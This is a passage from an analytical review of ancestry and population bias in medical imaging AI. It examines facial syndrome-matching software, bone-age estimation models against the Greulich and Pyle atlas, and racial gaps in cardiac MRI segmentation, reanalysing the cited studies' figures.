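|---|---|---|---|
| European | 445 | 56.2% | 52.4% |
| East Asian | 31 | 37.8% | 55.8% |
| Latin American or Hispanic | 28 | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| Sub-Saharan African | 18 | 28.9% | 54.2% |
| South-East Asian | 5 | 24.4% | 72.1% |
| All 13 groups, weighted equally | 631 | 49.65% | 66.90% |

The headline gain of 17 points is an average that weights each ancestry equally, so five South-East Asian images count as much as 445 European ones. This is a reasonable way to test whether a tool serves every group, but it makes the average depend on some very small samples. If every image is weighted equally, the gain is only about 2 points, because 70% of the test images show Europeans, for whom accuracy fell. Among non-European patients alone, accuracy rose from about 48% to about 64%. This increase is probably the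 best single summary of the benefit, since it depends less on the smallest groups.

The abstract reports a gain in top-5 accuracy of 11.29 points, based on a European-only average of 69.95%. But the results for the 13 groups average 67.95%, which makes the gain 13.29 points.

Accuracy for Europeans fell by 3.82 points, or about 17 images out of 445. Lesmann and colleagues call this marginal, but their own figures contradict the abstract's claim that the improvement came without any decrease for Europeans. The diverse network had trained on a third fewer European images. A developer who adds non-European patients to an existing collection would not have to remove any Europeans, so accuracy for Europeans would probably fall less than it did in this experiment.

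### Enlarging the gallery

The gallery affects accuracy separately from training. In a second experiment, Lesmann and colleagues kept the trained network unchanged and began with a gallery of 4,911 European images. They added non-European images in steps of 10% until all 3,883 were included, and repeated this with ten random samples. Top-1 accuracy rose clearly for non-European patients and stayed the same for Europeans.

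A likely reason is that a patient's nearest match depends on everything the vector captures, including features unrelated to the disorder. If every gallery patient with Noonan syndrome is European, the vector of a Rwandan child with the syndrome may be closer to that of a Rwandan child with a different disorder. Adding a Rwandan patient with Noonan syndrome to the gallery gives the software a better match. This is much cheaper for a hospital than retraining the network, but it can only help if the network's vectors already separate the disorders in that population.

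Adding more disorders to the gallery can lower accuracy because it gives the software more ways to be wrong. The experiment added new faces for disorders the network had trained on. Hustinx and colleagues tested disorders that were absent from training, first against a gallery of similarly uncommon disorders and then against one that also held 12,577 images of the common ones. Top-1 accuracy fell from 31.24% to 19.38%. The larger gallery is closer to real use, since a doctor doesn't know beforehand which kind of disorder a child has.

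### How the mix of disorders can hide a gap

GestaltMatcher was 16.96 percentage points less accurate for African patients than for Europeans on the only six disorders with test images from both groups. On the full test set, its top-1 accuracy was higher for African patients (62.07%) than for Europeans (55.45%), but the two groups had different disorders.

| Disorders | African images correct | European images correct |
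|---|---|---|
| The six in both groups | 9 of 14 (64%) | 26 of 32 (81%) |
| All others | 9 of 15 (60%) | 264 of 491 (54%) |
| Total | 18 of 29 (62%) | 290 of 523 (55%) |

The six shared disorders make up almost half of the African images but only 6% of the European ones. The other European images cover a long list of disorders, including extremely rare ones that the software often gets wrong. The overall figures therefore compare an easier set of African cases with a harder set of European ones.

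The gap between African and European patients on the shared disorders is uncertain. With only 14 African images, it amounts to between two and three photographs, and the 95% confidence intervals run from 39% to 84% for African patients and from 65% to 91% for Europeans. The gap is smaller in the Asian comparison, which covers 36 shared disorders. Accuracy there was 57.83% on 83 Asian images and 64.75% on 139 European images. Restricting the comparisons to shared disorders doesn't fully remove the effect of differences in which disorders each group has, because one group may still have more patients with the easier ones. A better comparison would calculate accuracy for each disorder and then average across disorders.

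### One model for everyone or one for each population

Lesmann and colleagues ask whether each ancestry needs its own model or whether one model trained on diverse data can serve everyone. They cite the Congolese retraining as a sign that one model is enough, but the retrained model's false alarms make that evidence weaker than they suggest.

The case for local models comes mainly from a group at Children's National Hospital in Washington. Porras, Bramble and colleagues (2021), in *Facial Analysis Technology for the Detection of Down Syndrome*, photographed 66 Congolese children with Down syndrome and 66 healthy ones using a phone app. They trained a classifier on all the children but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every child. They compared the results with those of two of their earlier models, one trained on patients from around the world and one on patients of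 African descent, none of them Congolese.

The local model correctly identified 63 of the 66 children with Down syndrome and wrongly flagged 8 of the 66 healthy children. The global model also identified 63, but it wrongly flagged 29 healthy children. The African-descent model identified 59 and wrongly flagged 23, so overall it was hardly more accurate than the global model. Porras and colleagues argue that Africa's genetic diversity is too great for a single African model. If they are right, grouping patients by continent may bring little benefit, and local models would need new patients from every region.

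Some of the local model's advantage may come from its threshold, which the team chose to maximise accuracy on these same 132 children. The global model had the same sensitivity but too many false alarms, as one might expect if its threshold were too low for Congolese faces. Raising that threshold could fix part of the problem without retraining. The local model had also trained on photographs from the same phone app and the same places as its test images. In a harder test, it correctly cleared five of eight children whom clinicians had suspected of having Down syndrome but whose genetic tests were negative.

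In their Noonan study, Porras, Summar and Linguraru tried to distinguish Noonan syndrome from Williams–Beuren syndrome, which can look similar, using photographs of 161 patients with Noonan and 286 with Williams–Beuren. A single model for everyone classified 85.68% of the patients correctly. Separate models for African-descent, Asian, white and Latin American patients classified 90.38% correctly (p = 0.024), or 21 more patients out of 447. Each separate model used its own selection of facial measurements, and the team chose the number of measurements using the same patients it tested the models on. With only 63 patients in the African-descent group, this could overstate the separate models' accuracy.

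Both studies also used small classifiers that work from a short list of measurements, five in the Congolese model and 14 in the global Noonan model. Such a small classifier can hardly learn different rules for different populations. Jones and Glocker's experiments suggest that a large neural network can do so when the image reveals the patient's group, as a face often does. The results from Washington may therefore be weak evidence on whether GestaltMatcher needs to be split up.

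Separate models are hard to apply to patients of mixed ancestry, because someone has to decide which model to use. Echeverry-Quiceno, Candelo and colleagues (2023), in *Population-specific facial traits and diagnosis accuracy of genetic and rare diseases*, tested Face2Gene in south-west Colombia, where most people have Amerindian, African and European ancestors in varying proportions. Face2Gene ranked Down syndrome first for all 19 Colombian patients who had it, and for all 45 Europeans in a comparison set. The strength of the match ranged from very high to very low among the Colombians, while no European scored below medium. The Colombians with the weakest matches seemed to have mixed ancestry, although the team judged this from their appearance.

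For Noonan syndrome, Face2Gene was right for 6 of 9 Colombians and all 24 Europeans. The European photographs came from published collections, which may favour textbook cases, and some could have been in Face2Gene's training data. Either would widen the gap. Face2Gene put the right answer first for none of the 11 Colombian patients with Morquio syndrome and only 1 of the 12 with neurofibromatosis type 1. Neither result is evidence about ancestry, because Echeverry-Quiceno and colleagues found no European photographs to compare. Neurofibromatosis also changed the patients' faces so little that they did not differ from those of healthy Colombians by a statistically significant amount.

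For networks like GestaltMatcher, one model trained on diverse patients, with a gallery that includes local patients, looks like a better starting point than a separate model for each population. It can use what different populations have in common, and it doesn't require assigning each patient to a group. A local model may still make sense for a narrow job such as screening for Down syndrome in Kinshasa. The question remains open because none of these studies trained a large network both ways and tested the two versions on the same patients.

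### Combining photographs

By 2026 the GestaltMatcher Database had grown to 15,381 images of 11,548 patients with 710 disorders. Hustinx and colleagues used it to improve the ranking without retraining the network. In the standard method, a disorder with hundreds of gallery images is more likely to have one that resembles the patient by chance. Their method also compares the patient with the average vector of everyone who has the disorder. The distance to this average makes up three quarters of the final distance, and the distance to the nearest single face makes up the rest. If a patient has several photographs, the method averages those too.

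Top-1 accuracy rose from 38.52% to 48.82% for disorders in the training data and from 19.38% to 23.79% for disorders not in it. These figures are lower than those from 2024 partly because every disorder counts equally in them, regardless of how few patients it has.

Hustinx and colleagues give no results by ancestry, and they warn that averaging may not help for ancestries in which the network separates disorders poorly. Averaging could conceivably make the results worse. If most gallery patients with a disorder are European, the average face will be close to a European one, and a single African patient will barely change it. The nearest-face part of the score would still reflect that patient, but that part now makes up only a quarter of the score. Running the test separately for each ancestry would show whether this happens.

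### Synthetic faces

Privacy rules and the rarity of the disorders make real photographs hard to collect, so some researchers generate synthetic ones. In *Synthetic Data Alone is Enough?*, Feng, Long and colleagues (2026) trained six networks entirely on synthetic faces and tested them on real patients with 103 rare conditions. An image generator had produced 100 faces per condition from the few real photographs available.

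The results were mixed, and accuracy was low throughout. The FaceNet network reached a top-1 accuracy of 13.3% when trained on about 8,000 synthetic images, compared with 9.9% when trained on real photographs. The DenseNet network reached 11.5% with synthetic images and 15.9% with real ones, the best result overall. Guessing would be right about 1% of the time. Going from 8,000 to 10,000 synthetic images lowered top-1 accuracy in all six networks, perhaps because the extra images were the least like real patients.

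Feng and colleagues did not analyse ancestry either. In principle, a generator could produce images of a syndrome in populations with few photographs. But if its training photographs show the syndrome only in Europeans, its images of anyone else are extrapolations, and the Noonan reports suggest that these could be wrong. Checking them requires real patients from the missing population, though perhaps fewer than training would.

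Measuring faces could help with that check. *FaceKit* (2026) describes a program that locates 478 points on a face and calculates 120 proportions from them, such as how far apart the eyes are. It can also generate synthetic faces for a disorder. The developers ran it on 4,559 photographs of patients with 50 rare diseases and found that head angle can distort the measurements. Healthy controls had turned their heads more than patients had, and most of the apparent difference in facial symmetry between the two groups disappeared among faces at similar angles.

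## Estimating bone age in children unlike the reference population

A genetic test can often show whether a face-matching program suggested the right syndrome, but no such test exists for bone age. Bone age expresses how mature a child's skeleton is as the age at which a typical child reaches that stage. A ten-year-old whose hand X-ray looks like a typical eight-year-old's has a bone age of eight. Doctors usually estimate bone age from an X-ray of the left hand and wrist. Much of a young child's wrist is still cartilage, which hardly shows on an X-ray and turns to bone in a fairly regular order. In adolescence, the growth plates near the ends of the bones close.

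Doctors most often order the test because a child seems too short. *Comparison of bone age assessment using manual Greulich and Pyle method* reports that, of 260 bone-age X-rays in South Africa, 44.6% were for short stature, 24.2% for monitoring growth and 16.9% for tall stature, a category that included early puberty. The result helps doctors decide when to start or stop hormone treatment, and helps surgeons time operations on growing bones.

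Most doctors estimate bone age by finding the closest match to a child's hand X-ray in the Greulich and Pyle atlas. The edition in use dates from 1959 and has 31 reference X-rays for girls and 29 for boys. The children in it came mainly from White, upper-middle-class families in northern Ohio who took part in a growth study between 1931 and 1942. Matching also depends partly on judgement. Cundy and colleagues found in 1988 that readers' estimates differed by more than two years for 10% of children with legs of unequal length.

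### How a model inherits the atlas

Most bone-age models learn from X-rays that the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) released for a competition in 2017. The training set has 12,611 images from two US hospitals, and each label combines six atlas readings. Training moves a model's output towards these labels, so the model learns to imitate people reading the atlas. The gap between its output and a child's true age has two parts:

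model − true age = (model − atlas reading) + (atlas reading − true age).

Training reduces only the model's disagreement with the atlas. Suppose that healthy ten-year-old girls today have hands that match, on average, the atlas picture for 10 years and 8 months. A model that copied the atlas perfectly would have no error on a test with atlas labels, but it would overestimate these girls' ages by an average of eight months. Adding X-rays of more varied children would not help if the new labels came from the same atlas. The reference has to suit the population, just as a reference for heart size in dogs has to suit the breed.

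For a single child, a gap between the atlas reading and true age isn't necessarily an error, because the test is meant to find children who mature early or late. Across a large group of healthy children, though, the early and late ones should roughly cancel out, so an average gap well away from zero suggests that the atlas doesn't fit that group.

It therefore matters whether a study reports mean absolute error, which ignores the direction of each error, or bias, which is the average of the signed errors. If a model estimates one child's bone age six months too high and another's six months too low, its mean absolute error is six months and its bias is zero.

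### Normal hands in Cincinnati

*Agreement between three state-of-the-art deep learning bone age estimation models* (Somasundaram, Ayyala and colleagues, 2026) reports the bias of three models trained on the RSNA images: one from Cincinnati Children's Hospital, one from Stanford University and one called MedImageInsight. The team tested them on 7,189 children aged 2 to 18 who had come to the Cincinnati hospital with a hand injury between 2010 and 2020. Radiologists had reported all the children's X-rays as entirely normal. All three models overestimated the children's ages, and the table gives the bias in months.

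| Group | Children | Cincinnati model | MedImageInsight | Stanford model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7,189 | +3.20 | +4.60 | +7.03 |
| Black | 1,594 | +5.33 | +6.20 | +9.33 |
| White | 5,182 | +2.42 | +3.97 | +6.22 |
| Hispanic | 216 | +8.24 | +10.17 | +11.81 |
| Non-Hispanic | 6,933 | +3.05 | +4.43 | +6.89 |
| 95% limits of agreement, all children | 7,189 | −23.9 to +30.3 | −23.0 to +32.2 | −20.5 to +34.6 |

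The limits of agreement are the range expected to contain the difference between bone age and true age for 95% of children. They span more than four years, and much of that is natural variation in how fast children mature. A shift of three to seven months is small by comparison, but it raises the estimates for the whole group, so children whose bones are maturing late look closer to normal and those whose bones are maturing early look further ahead. Somasundaram and colleagues warn that this could lead doctors to begin treatment at younger ages.

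The bias was 2.2 to 3.1 months larger in Black children than in White children, and 4.9 to 5.7 months larger in Hispanic children than in non-Hispanic children. Somasundaram and colleagues suggest that the smaller numbers of Black and Hispanic children may partly explain this, but a small sample makes an average less certain and doesn't systematically raise or lower it. With the Cincinnati model, the 95% confidence interval was 6.3 to 10.2 months for Hispanic children and 2.7 to 3.4 months for non-Hispanic children. With all three models, the intervals for Black and White children don't overlap either, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

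The cause is much less clear. The team had no data on weight, stage of puberty, nutrition or family income, which may differ between the groups and affect how quickly bones mature. They also did not search the children's medical records for hormone disorders, and injured children at one hospital may not represent children elsewhere. The models were trained on left hands, and more than half of these X-rays showed right hands, but that made less than a month's difference.

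The main explanation Somasundaram and colleagues suggest for the overall bias is that children now mature earlier than the children in the atlas did. They cite Wang and colleagues (2024), who studied 71,341 people in the US and found that the average age at first period fell from 12.5 years in those born between 1950 and 1969 to 11.9 in those born between 2000 and 2005.

They also argue that the models themselves cannot be the main cause, because their bias was small on 200 RSNA test images with atlas labels (0.92 months for the Cincinnati model, 3.7 for MedImageInsight and 0.04 for the Stanford model). This argument works better for some models than for others. Subtracting each figure from that model's bias in the Cincinnati children should leave the part due to the atlas, which should be the same for all three models because they assessed the same children. The remainders are 2.3 months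 for the Cincinnati model, 0.9 for MedImageInsight and 7.0 for the Stanford model.

Chance would move the averages from the 200 test images by only about a month, so at least some of the models must deviate from the atlas differently in Cincinnati than they did on the test images. This difference can't be measured from the study because nobody read the 7,189 X-rays against the atlas. The models' biases run in the same direction, which suggests that the atlas is out of date for these children, but the atlas could account for anywhere from about one to seven months of the bias.

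### Separating the model's error from the atlas's

Pape, Pfäffle and colleagues (2026), in *External Validation of Deeplasia for Automated Bone Age Assessment*, came closer to separating the two errors by using two groups of children at one hospital in Leipzig. They tested Deeplasia, an open-source program from Bonn, alongside commercial programs. Deeplasia's mean absolute error was 0.50 years (6 months) against three experts' atlas readings of X-rays from 306 children, and 0.92 years (11 months) against true age in 1,653 children X-rayed after an injury.

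Some of that increase is natural variation between children, so the bias is more informative. In girls, the five programs' biases relative to the experts' readings ranged from 2.5 months too young to 2 months too old. But the programs overestimated adolescent girls' true age by about 11 months. Three of the programs, including Deeplasia, tended to give older girls a lower bone age than the experts did, so most of the 11 months must come from the atlas.

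The result for boys is harder to interpret. The programs overestimated boys' true age by about 5 months, but four of the five had already given boys a bone age 2 to 4 months above the experts' readings. The pattern also differs from Cincinnati's, where two of the three models overestimated boys more than girls. Subtracting a fixed number of months from every child's result would therefore be a poor correction.

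The atlas seems to fit better in South Korea, at least on average. Somasundaram and colleagues cite a Korean study with a bias of −0.02 months at one hospital and 0.14 at another. *A Deep Learning-Based Pediatric Bone Age Assessment in Korean Pediatric Population* (Kim, 2022), an earlier thesis version of that research, gives 1.3 and 0.04 months for a commercial atlas-based model on slightly different samples.

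A bias near zero can still hide errors at particular ages. At the first hospital, Kim fitted a line to the model's errors:

bias in months = −5.3 + 0.061 × age in months.

This makes the estimate about 2 months too young at age 4 but 6 months too old at age 16. There was no significant trend at the second hospital, where the limits of agreement were about as wide as in Cincinnati, at roughly two years in either direction.

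A more direct remedy is to replace the atlas labels. Kim, Yoon and colleagues trained a model on 21,036 X-rays of Korean children with no known condition affecting their bones, using each child's true age as the label (*Bone Age Assessment Using Artificial Intelligence in Korean Pediatric Population*, 2023). The model learns to predict the average age of healthy Korean children with similar-looking hands, which makes it a new reference standard. Its mean absolute error against true age was 8.2 months at one hospital and 9.5 at a second, compared with 10.5 and 11.0 for the atlas-based model.

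The improvement is modest, and the thesis version of the new model slightly overestimated the ages of young children and slightly underestimated those of adolescents at both hospitals. This is expected from a model trained to keep its average error low, because when a hand could belong to children of several ages, a guess near the middle is likely to be least wrong.

In the country of Georgia, the error seems to have come from the program, Deeplasia, instead of the atlas. Seven local doctors read X-rays against the atlas for *Population-specific calibration and validation of an open-source bone age AI* (Rassmann, Abashishvili and colleagues, 2025). Their combined readings agreed well with the children's true ages on average, but Deeplasia's results were 2.85 months above the readings for girls and 5.35 months above them for boys.

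The team corrected this without retraining the network. Using 121 of the X-rays, they fitted a straight line for each sex. For boys it was

corrected bone age = 1.040 × Deeplasia's bone age − 9.86 months,

which takes off about 7.5 months at a bone age of 5 years and 2.7 months at 15 years. On the other 260 X-rays, the bias fell to −0.03 months for girls and 0.58 for boys, and the mean absolute error fell from 6.57 to 5.69 months. This is a cheap repair that other hospitals could copy, but its target was the local doctors' atlas readings. In Leipzig the same method would mostly have taught the program to reproduce the atlas's error more exactly.

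A model can also take a child's ethnicity as an input. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *An artificial intelligence-based bone age assessment model for Han and Tibetan children*, with a model trained on 18,927 X-rays, including 825 from Beijing and Lhasa. Its mean absolute error was almost the same for Han children (0.47 years) and Tibetan children (0.46 years). At a hospital 4,500 metres above sea level, which had supplied no training images, the error was 0.53 years, and the model tended to overestimate bone age up to age 12 and underestimate it after that.

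Liu and colleagues also used atlas readings as labels, so the model's equal errors do not show that the atlas suits both groups. At the high-altitude hospital, the children's average bone age by atlas reading was 9.8 years and their average true age was 11.3. Their bones may mature later because of altitude, nutrition or illness, or the atlas may fit them badly. The model's accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right.

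### Malformed hands

Children with skeletal dysplasias, genetic disorders that disturb bone growth, often need bone-age tests, but only about 30 of the roughly 14,000 images in the RSNA dataset (0.21%) come from children with a reported dysplasia. A model trained on this dataset might fail on hands with short, broad or misshapen bones.

Rassmann, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Deeplasia*, found a much smaller problem. Deeplasia averages the estimates of three neural networks that each take an image of the whole hand and the child's sex as input. The team trained it on the RSNA images and tested it on 568 X-rays of 189 German patients, each with one of seven confirmed genetic disorders that affect growth. Its mean absolute error was 5.84 months on these X-rays, compared with 3.87 months on the 200 standard test images.

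Malformation may not explain all of the roughly two months of extra error, because the two tests differ in other ways. The standard test images came from one of the hospitals that supplied the training images, and their reference bone ages combined six readings, while the German references combined only two. With fewer readings, individual mistakes cancel out less, so the program appears less accurate even if its estimates are just as good.

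A better comparison is with 1,383 X-rays of ordinary children in Los Angeles, which supplied no training images. Two raters had also read these X-rays, and Deeplasia's mean absolute error was 5.81 months, almost the same as for the German patients. The German collection also included 79 children whom doctors had referred for suspected growth problems but who had no diagnosed disorder. Deeplasia's error for them was 6.3 months, slightly higher than for the children with genetic disorders.

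The two raters of the malformed hands differed from each other by 9.5 months on average, compared with 4.4 months in Los Angeles. Some of Deeplasia's measured error on the malformed hands must therefore be the raters' own. Its size can be estimated from root-mean-square errors, which give large errors more weight. By that measure, the German raters differed by 12.8 months. If their mistakes were independent and similar in size, the average of their two readings would be off by half of that, or 6.4 months. Deeplasia's measured error was 7.5 months, which leaves

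√(7.5² − 6.4²) ≈ 3.9 months

for the program itself. The same calculation gives 6.9 months in Los Angeles, which would make Deeplasia far better on malformed hands than on ordinary ones. That is hard to believe, so the assumptions are probably wrong somewhere. The Los Angeles raters may have shared habits that differed from those of the RSNA readers, or the German raters may have misread some malformed hands in the same way as the program did. But the calculation does show how little the gap between 3.87 and 5.84 months says about malformation.

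In Leipzig, where three experts provided the reference, Deeplasia's error on ordinary hands was about 5.3 months, between its errors against six raters and against two. (One of Pape and colleagues had also worked on Deeplasia.) But the number of raters doesn't fully explain the differences, because the error in Georgia was 6.57 months against seven raters.

In *Validation of a deep learning algorithm for bone age estimation among patients*, Serpa, Elias Neto and colleagues (2023) tested another RSNA-trained model on 714 X-rays in São Paulo. Its mean absolute error was 7.68 months, compared with 4.38 months on the standard test images. Only one radiologist provided the reference bone ages, so the increase is weak evidence that the model works less well on Brazilian children. The team found no significant difference by race, but with only 23 Black patients they could easily have missed one.

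Deeplasia's average also conceals differences between disorders, which vary greatly in how much they alter the hand.

| Disorder | X-rays | Deeplasia's mean absolute error (months) | Average difference between raters (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achondroplasia | 25 | 7.3 | 13.3 |
| Pseudohypoparathyroidism | 30 | 7.5 | 13.9 |
| Hypochondroplasia | 44 | 7.2 | 11.6 |
| SHOX gene mutation | 198 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
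| Turner syndrome | 122 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| Noonan syndrome | 80 | 4.3 | 8.9 |

The severe conditions in the set are achondroplasia, a common cause of dwarfism, and pseudohypoparathyroidism, a hormone disorder that can shorten the bones of the hand. Together they account for less than a tenth of the 568 X-rays. Deeplasia's error was higher for both, but the raters also disagreed more on these X-rays, so it is unclear how much of the increase is due to the program.

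A follow-up study offers better evidence that severe malformation reduces accuracy. Skaf, Fardipour and colleagues (2026), in *Automated bone age assessment in rare pediatric growth disorders*, tested Deeplasia on 186 X-rays of patients with lysosomal storage disorders, in which cells cannot break down certain large molecules. Five raters provided the reference bone ages. The mean absolute error was 7.13 months overall, 3.87 months for a disorder that leaves the bones nearly normal (mucopolysaccharidosis III) and 9.53 months for one that deforms them badly (mucopolysaccharidosis II), although those two groups had only 24 and 19 X-rays. For two patients, Deeplasia's estimate was more than 30 months below the raters' average and lower than all five individual readings. Many of the X-rays were decades old and of poor quality, which may have added to the errors.

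Skaf and colleagues conclude that abnormal hands are harder for Deeplasia than normal ones, as they are for people. They also report an error of 5.95 months on 950 X-rays of patients with other hormonal and genetic disorders. This isn't fully independent support for the 2023 result, because the patients came from the same clinics and the two collections probably overlap. Both contain exactly 30 X-rays of patients with pseudohypoparathyroidism. Deeplasia's error on that disorder was 7.5 months in 2023 and 9.1 months in 2026. If the X-rays are the same, changing the raters was enough to raise the measured error by 1.6 months.

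Deeplasia may be more useful for following a child over time than for a single reading, because an error that stays the same from one visit to the next cancels out. Rassmann, Keller and colleagues estimated its repeatability by measuring how far each bone age fell from a straight line between the ones before and after it. Its readings were off by 2.7 months, compared with 5.6 months for raters who did not know the patient's age or earlier results.

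### Refusing to read an image

BoneXpert, a commercial program from the Danish company Visiana, derives a bone age from the shape, brightness and texture of individual bones. *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination* (Martin, Calder and colleagues, 2022) describes a built-in check that rejects an image, giving no result, if the program is at risk of analysing it incorrectly.

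BoneXpert rarely rejects images of ordinary hands. *Automated Determination of Bone Age in a Modern Chinese Population* reports that an earlier version rejected only 12 good-quality images out of about 6,000, or 0.2%. Visiana's H. H. Thodberg told Rassmann and colleagues that the software rejects about half of achondroplasia images. When they ran it on their own collection, it rejected 11 of the 25 achondroplasia images and 7 of the 30 pseudohypoparathyroidism images, but none of the other 647.

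The rejected images do seem to have been harder. Deeplasia's mean absolute error was 9.4 months on those 18, compared with 5.9 on the rest. But the two raters differed by 13 to 14 months on these disorders, more than the 9.4-month error, so a doctor who reads a rejected image alone may do no better than Deeplasia would have. After a refusal, though, the doctor knows the image is difficult and can ask a colleague for a second reading, whereas Deeplasia gives a number for every hand without marking the doubtful ones.

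Other classifiers could also refuse doubtful cases as a safeguard, but BoneXpert's check didn't catch every problem. Among the achondroplasia images it accepted, its accuracy was visibly worse for children under 5. BoneXpert also doesn't report on the shape and structure of the bones, which a doctor reading the X-ray by hand would examine. *A comprehensive validation study of the latest version of BoneXpert* warns that a child with a mild or moderate dysplasia could therefore receive a plausible bone age while the disorder goes unnoticed.

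## Heart scans and the body fat around the heart

On heart scans, errors may come from tissue next to the heart, whereas in the earlier cases the unfamiliar anatomy was mostly in the part being assessed, such as an infant's chest or a malformed hand. Researchers at King's College London found that networks outlined the heart less accurately in racial groups that were scarce in the training data, and they traced part of the difference to areas of the image outside the heart. They suspect body fat, which is plausible, but later accounts overstate how certain this is.

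### What the outlines are for

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can film the beating heart in a stack of slices. The left ventricle pumps blood around the body, and the right ventricle pumps it to the lungs. On each slice, the software outlines the blood in both ventricles and the muscle around the left one, once when the ventricles are fullest and again when they are emptiest.

Counting the voxels (three-dimensional pixels) inside an outline gives a volume. In the scans used here, a voxel measures 1.8 × 1.8 × 8 mm, or about 0.026 mL, so a ventricle holding 150 mL fills about 5,800 of them. Two volumes give the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the ventricle pumps out with each beat:

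ejection fraction = (fullest volume − emptiest volume) / fullest volume.

Doctors use ejection fraction to classify heart failure. An ejection fraction of 50% or more counts as preserved, 41% to 49% as mildly reduced, and 40% or less as reduced. If a ventricle shrinks from 150 mL to 74 mL as it contracts, its ejection fraction is 51%. If the software outlines the contracted ventricle 4 mL too large, the result is 48%, and the patient is classified as mildly reduced instead of preserved.

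### How accuracy moved with the training mix

All the main studies use UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 people in the UK, 94% of them White. *Fairness in Cardiac MR Image Analysis* (Puyol-Antón, Ruijsink and colleagues, 2021) trained nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation network, on participants who were about 80% White. Its mean Dice score was 0.935 for White subjects and 0.859 for Black subjects. Men and women, who were about equally common in the training data, had nearly identical scores. A second analysis, *Fairness in Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Puyol-Antón, Ruijsink and colleagues, 2022), covered 5,660 people without heart disease and found corresponding scores of 0.924 and 0.860 for White and Black subjects.

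Those gaps may have come from the racial mix of the training data, and changing that mix is a better way to test this. Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic study of race and sex bias*, trained several networks on 176 people each and tested them on the same 84 people. When all the training subjects were White, the median Dice score was 0.953 for White subjects and 0.924 for Black subjects. When a quarter were Black, the scores were 0.954 and 0.956. When all were Black, they were 0.928 and 0.970, which reversed the original gap. The comparison between White and Asian subjects showed the same pattern.

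The size of the gap also depends on the network. In *An investigation into the impact of deep learning model choice*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with four network designs and matched the subjects by age. The table shows the median Dice score for White subjects minus that for Black subjects.

| Black share of training set | nnU-Net | U-Net | Swin-Unet | DeepLabv3+ |
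|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.031 | +0.088 | +0.180 | +0.044 |
| 25% | −0.018 | +0.022 | −0.014 | −0.001 |
| 50% | −0.033 | −0.019 | −0.021 | −0.008 |
| 75% | −0.043 | +0.008 | −0.036 | −0.011 |
| 100% | −0.074 | −0.008 | −0.048 | −0.027 |

With no Black subjects in training, the gap was almost six times as large for Swin-Unet as for nnU-Net, although both were trained on the same scans. Including 44 Black subjects among the 176 training subjects removed most or all of the gap for every model design.

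When the training data contained equal numbers from each racial group, Dice scores were higher for Black subjects than for White subjects. In their 2022 study, Lee and colleagues suggest that White subjects' hearts may vary more and so be harder to outline. Black subjects' hearts were also slightly larger on average, and Dice favours large structures. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because Asian subjects had smaller hearts than White subjects and also scored higher than them after balanced training.

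The large gaps in the first two studies are harder to explain. The 2022 analysis by Puyol-Antón and colleagues had 190 Black subjects in its training and validation data, yet its gap of 0.064 was about twice the gap Lee's group found for the same type of network trained with no Black subjects. The 2022 data included far more White subjects than Black subjects, which may have fitted the network more closely to White bodies.

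Another possible factor is who drew the reference outlines. Two core laboratories traced 4,975 of the 5,660 scans, and two cardiologists at a London hospital traced the other 685. The tracing site contributed to the differences in Dice score, and Puyol-Antón and colleagues attributed this to differences in how the sites worked. The gap between races remained after they adjusted for site. But if the hospital traced mostly minority subjects, it would be hard to separate the effect of race from that of drawing habits by statistical adjustment.

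### Whether the errors reach the diagnosis

A lower Dice score matters to a patient only if it changes a measurement. In the same analysis, estimates of the left ventricle's ejection fraction were off by an average of 2.1 percentage points in White subjects, 3.3 in Black subjects and 4.7 in Chinese subjects. The average error in heart muscle mass was smaller in Black subjects than in White subjects.

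The team also tested a network on 150 people with cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. Based on the reported percentages, it was wrong about whether 8 of the 107 White patients and 10 of the 43 patients from minority groups had a preserved ejection fraction. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, but only eight of the 43 were Black, so the result is weak evidence about any single group.

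When Lee's group varied the mix of training data in 2022, they saw no clear racial pattern in the errors for volumes and ejection fraction, even where Dice scores differed significantly. Errors in the volumes measured when the heart is fullest and emptiest can partly cancel out in the ejection fraction, and an outline can be slightly misplaced and still enclose the right volume. The evidence for a gap in Dice scores is therefore stronger than the evidence for harm to patients.

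A newer model, CineMA, has been tested differently. *A versatile foundation model for cine cardiac magnetic resonance image analysis tasks* (2025) had no expert measurements to compare it with, so the paper assumes that a fair model would find a good ejection fraction equally often in White and non-White subjects. That assumption is doubtful. In the manual measurements from 2022, the average ejection fraction was 59% in White subjects, 63% in Black subjects and 65% in Asian subjects, so an accurate model could fail the test.

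### Where the difference between groups lies

To find the cause, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, selected 218 Black and 218 White subjects from UK Biobank, matched by sex and by age to within a year. A segmentation network can only treat the groups differently if its input differs between them. To find out which parts of the scan differ, the researchers trained a separate network to predict a person's race from one slice, a task where guessing would be right half the time. They then removed parts of the input and measured how accuracy changed.

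| What the network received | Accuracy in predicting race |
|---|---|
| The whole image | 95.9% |
| Only the experts' outlines of the heart | 74.2% |
| The image cropped to the heart | 55.4% |
| The whole image with the heart blurred | 91.3% |

Heart size and shape are unlikely to be the main source of the difference between the groups, because the outlines were much less informative than the images. Size and shape probably still play some part, since 74.2% is well above chance and earlier research had found a heavier left ventricle in Black people. Drawing habits are a less likely explanation here, because Lee and colleagues report that the images were randomised among ten experts who had no information about race.

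*An investigation into the causes of race bias* (Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2024, preprint) reports that the networks that received images had already been trained on a large collection of photographs, while the one that received only outlines started from random weights. Some of the 22-point difference may come from that earlier training.

Blurring the heart lowered the network's accuracy at predicting race by less than 5 points. The rest of the chest is therefore enough to predict race fairly reliably, without the heart's texture and fine detail.

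Cropping is the reverse test, and it reduced accuracy to 55.4%, close to chance. The heart itself therefore probably doesn't hold an easy clue that the network wasn't using because it relied on the surroundings. But the hearts may still look different. The cropped image contains the heart whose outline alone gave 74.2%, so a better-trained network should have scored above 55.4%. One possible reason for the gap is that the uncropped outlines also show where the heart sits in the frame, which could depend on the build of the chest.

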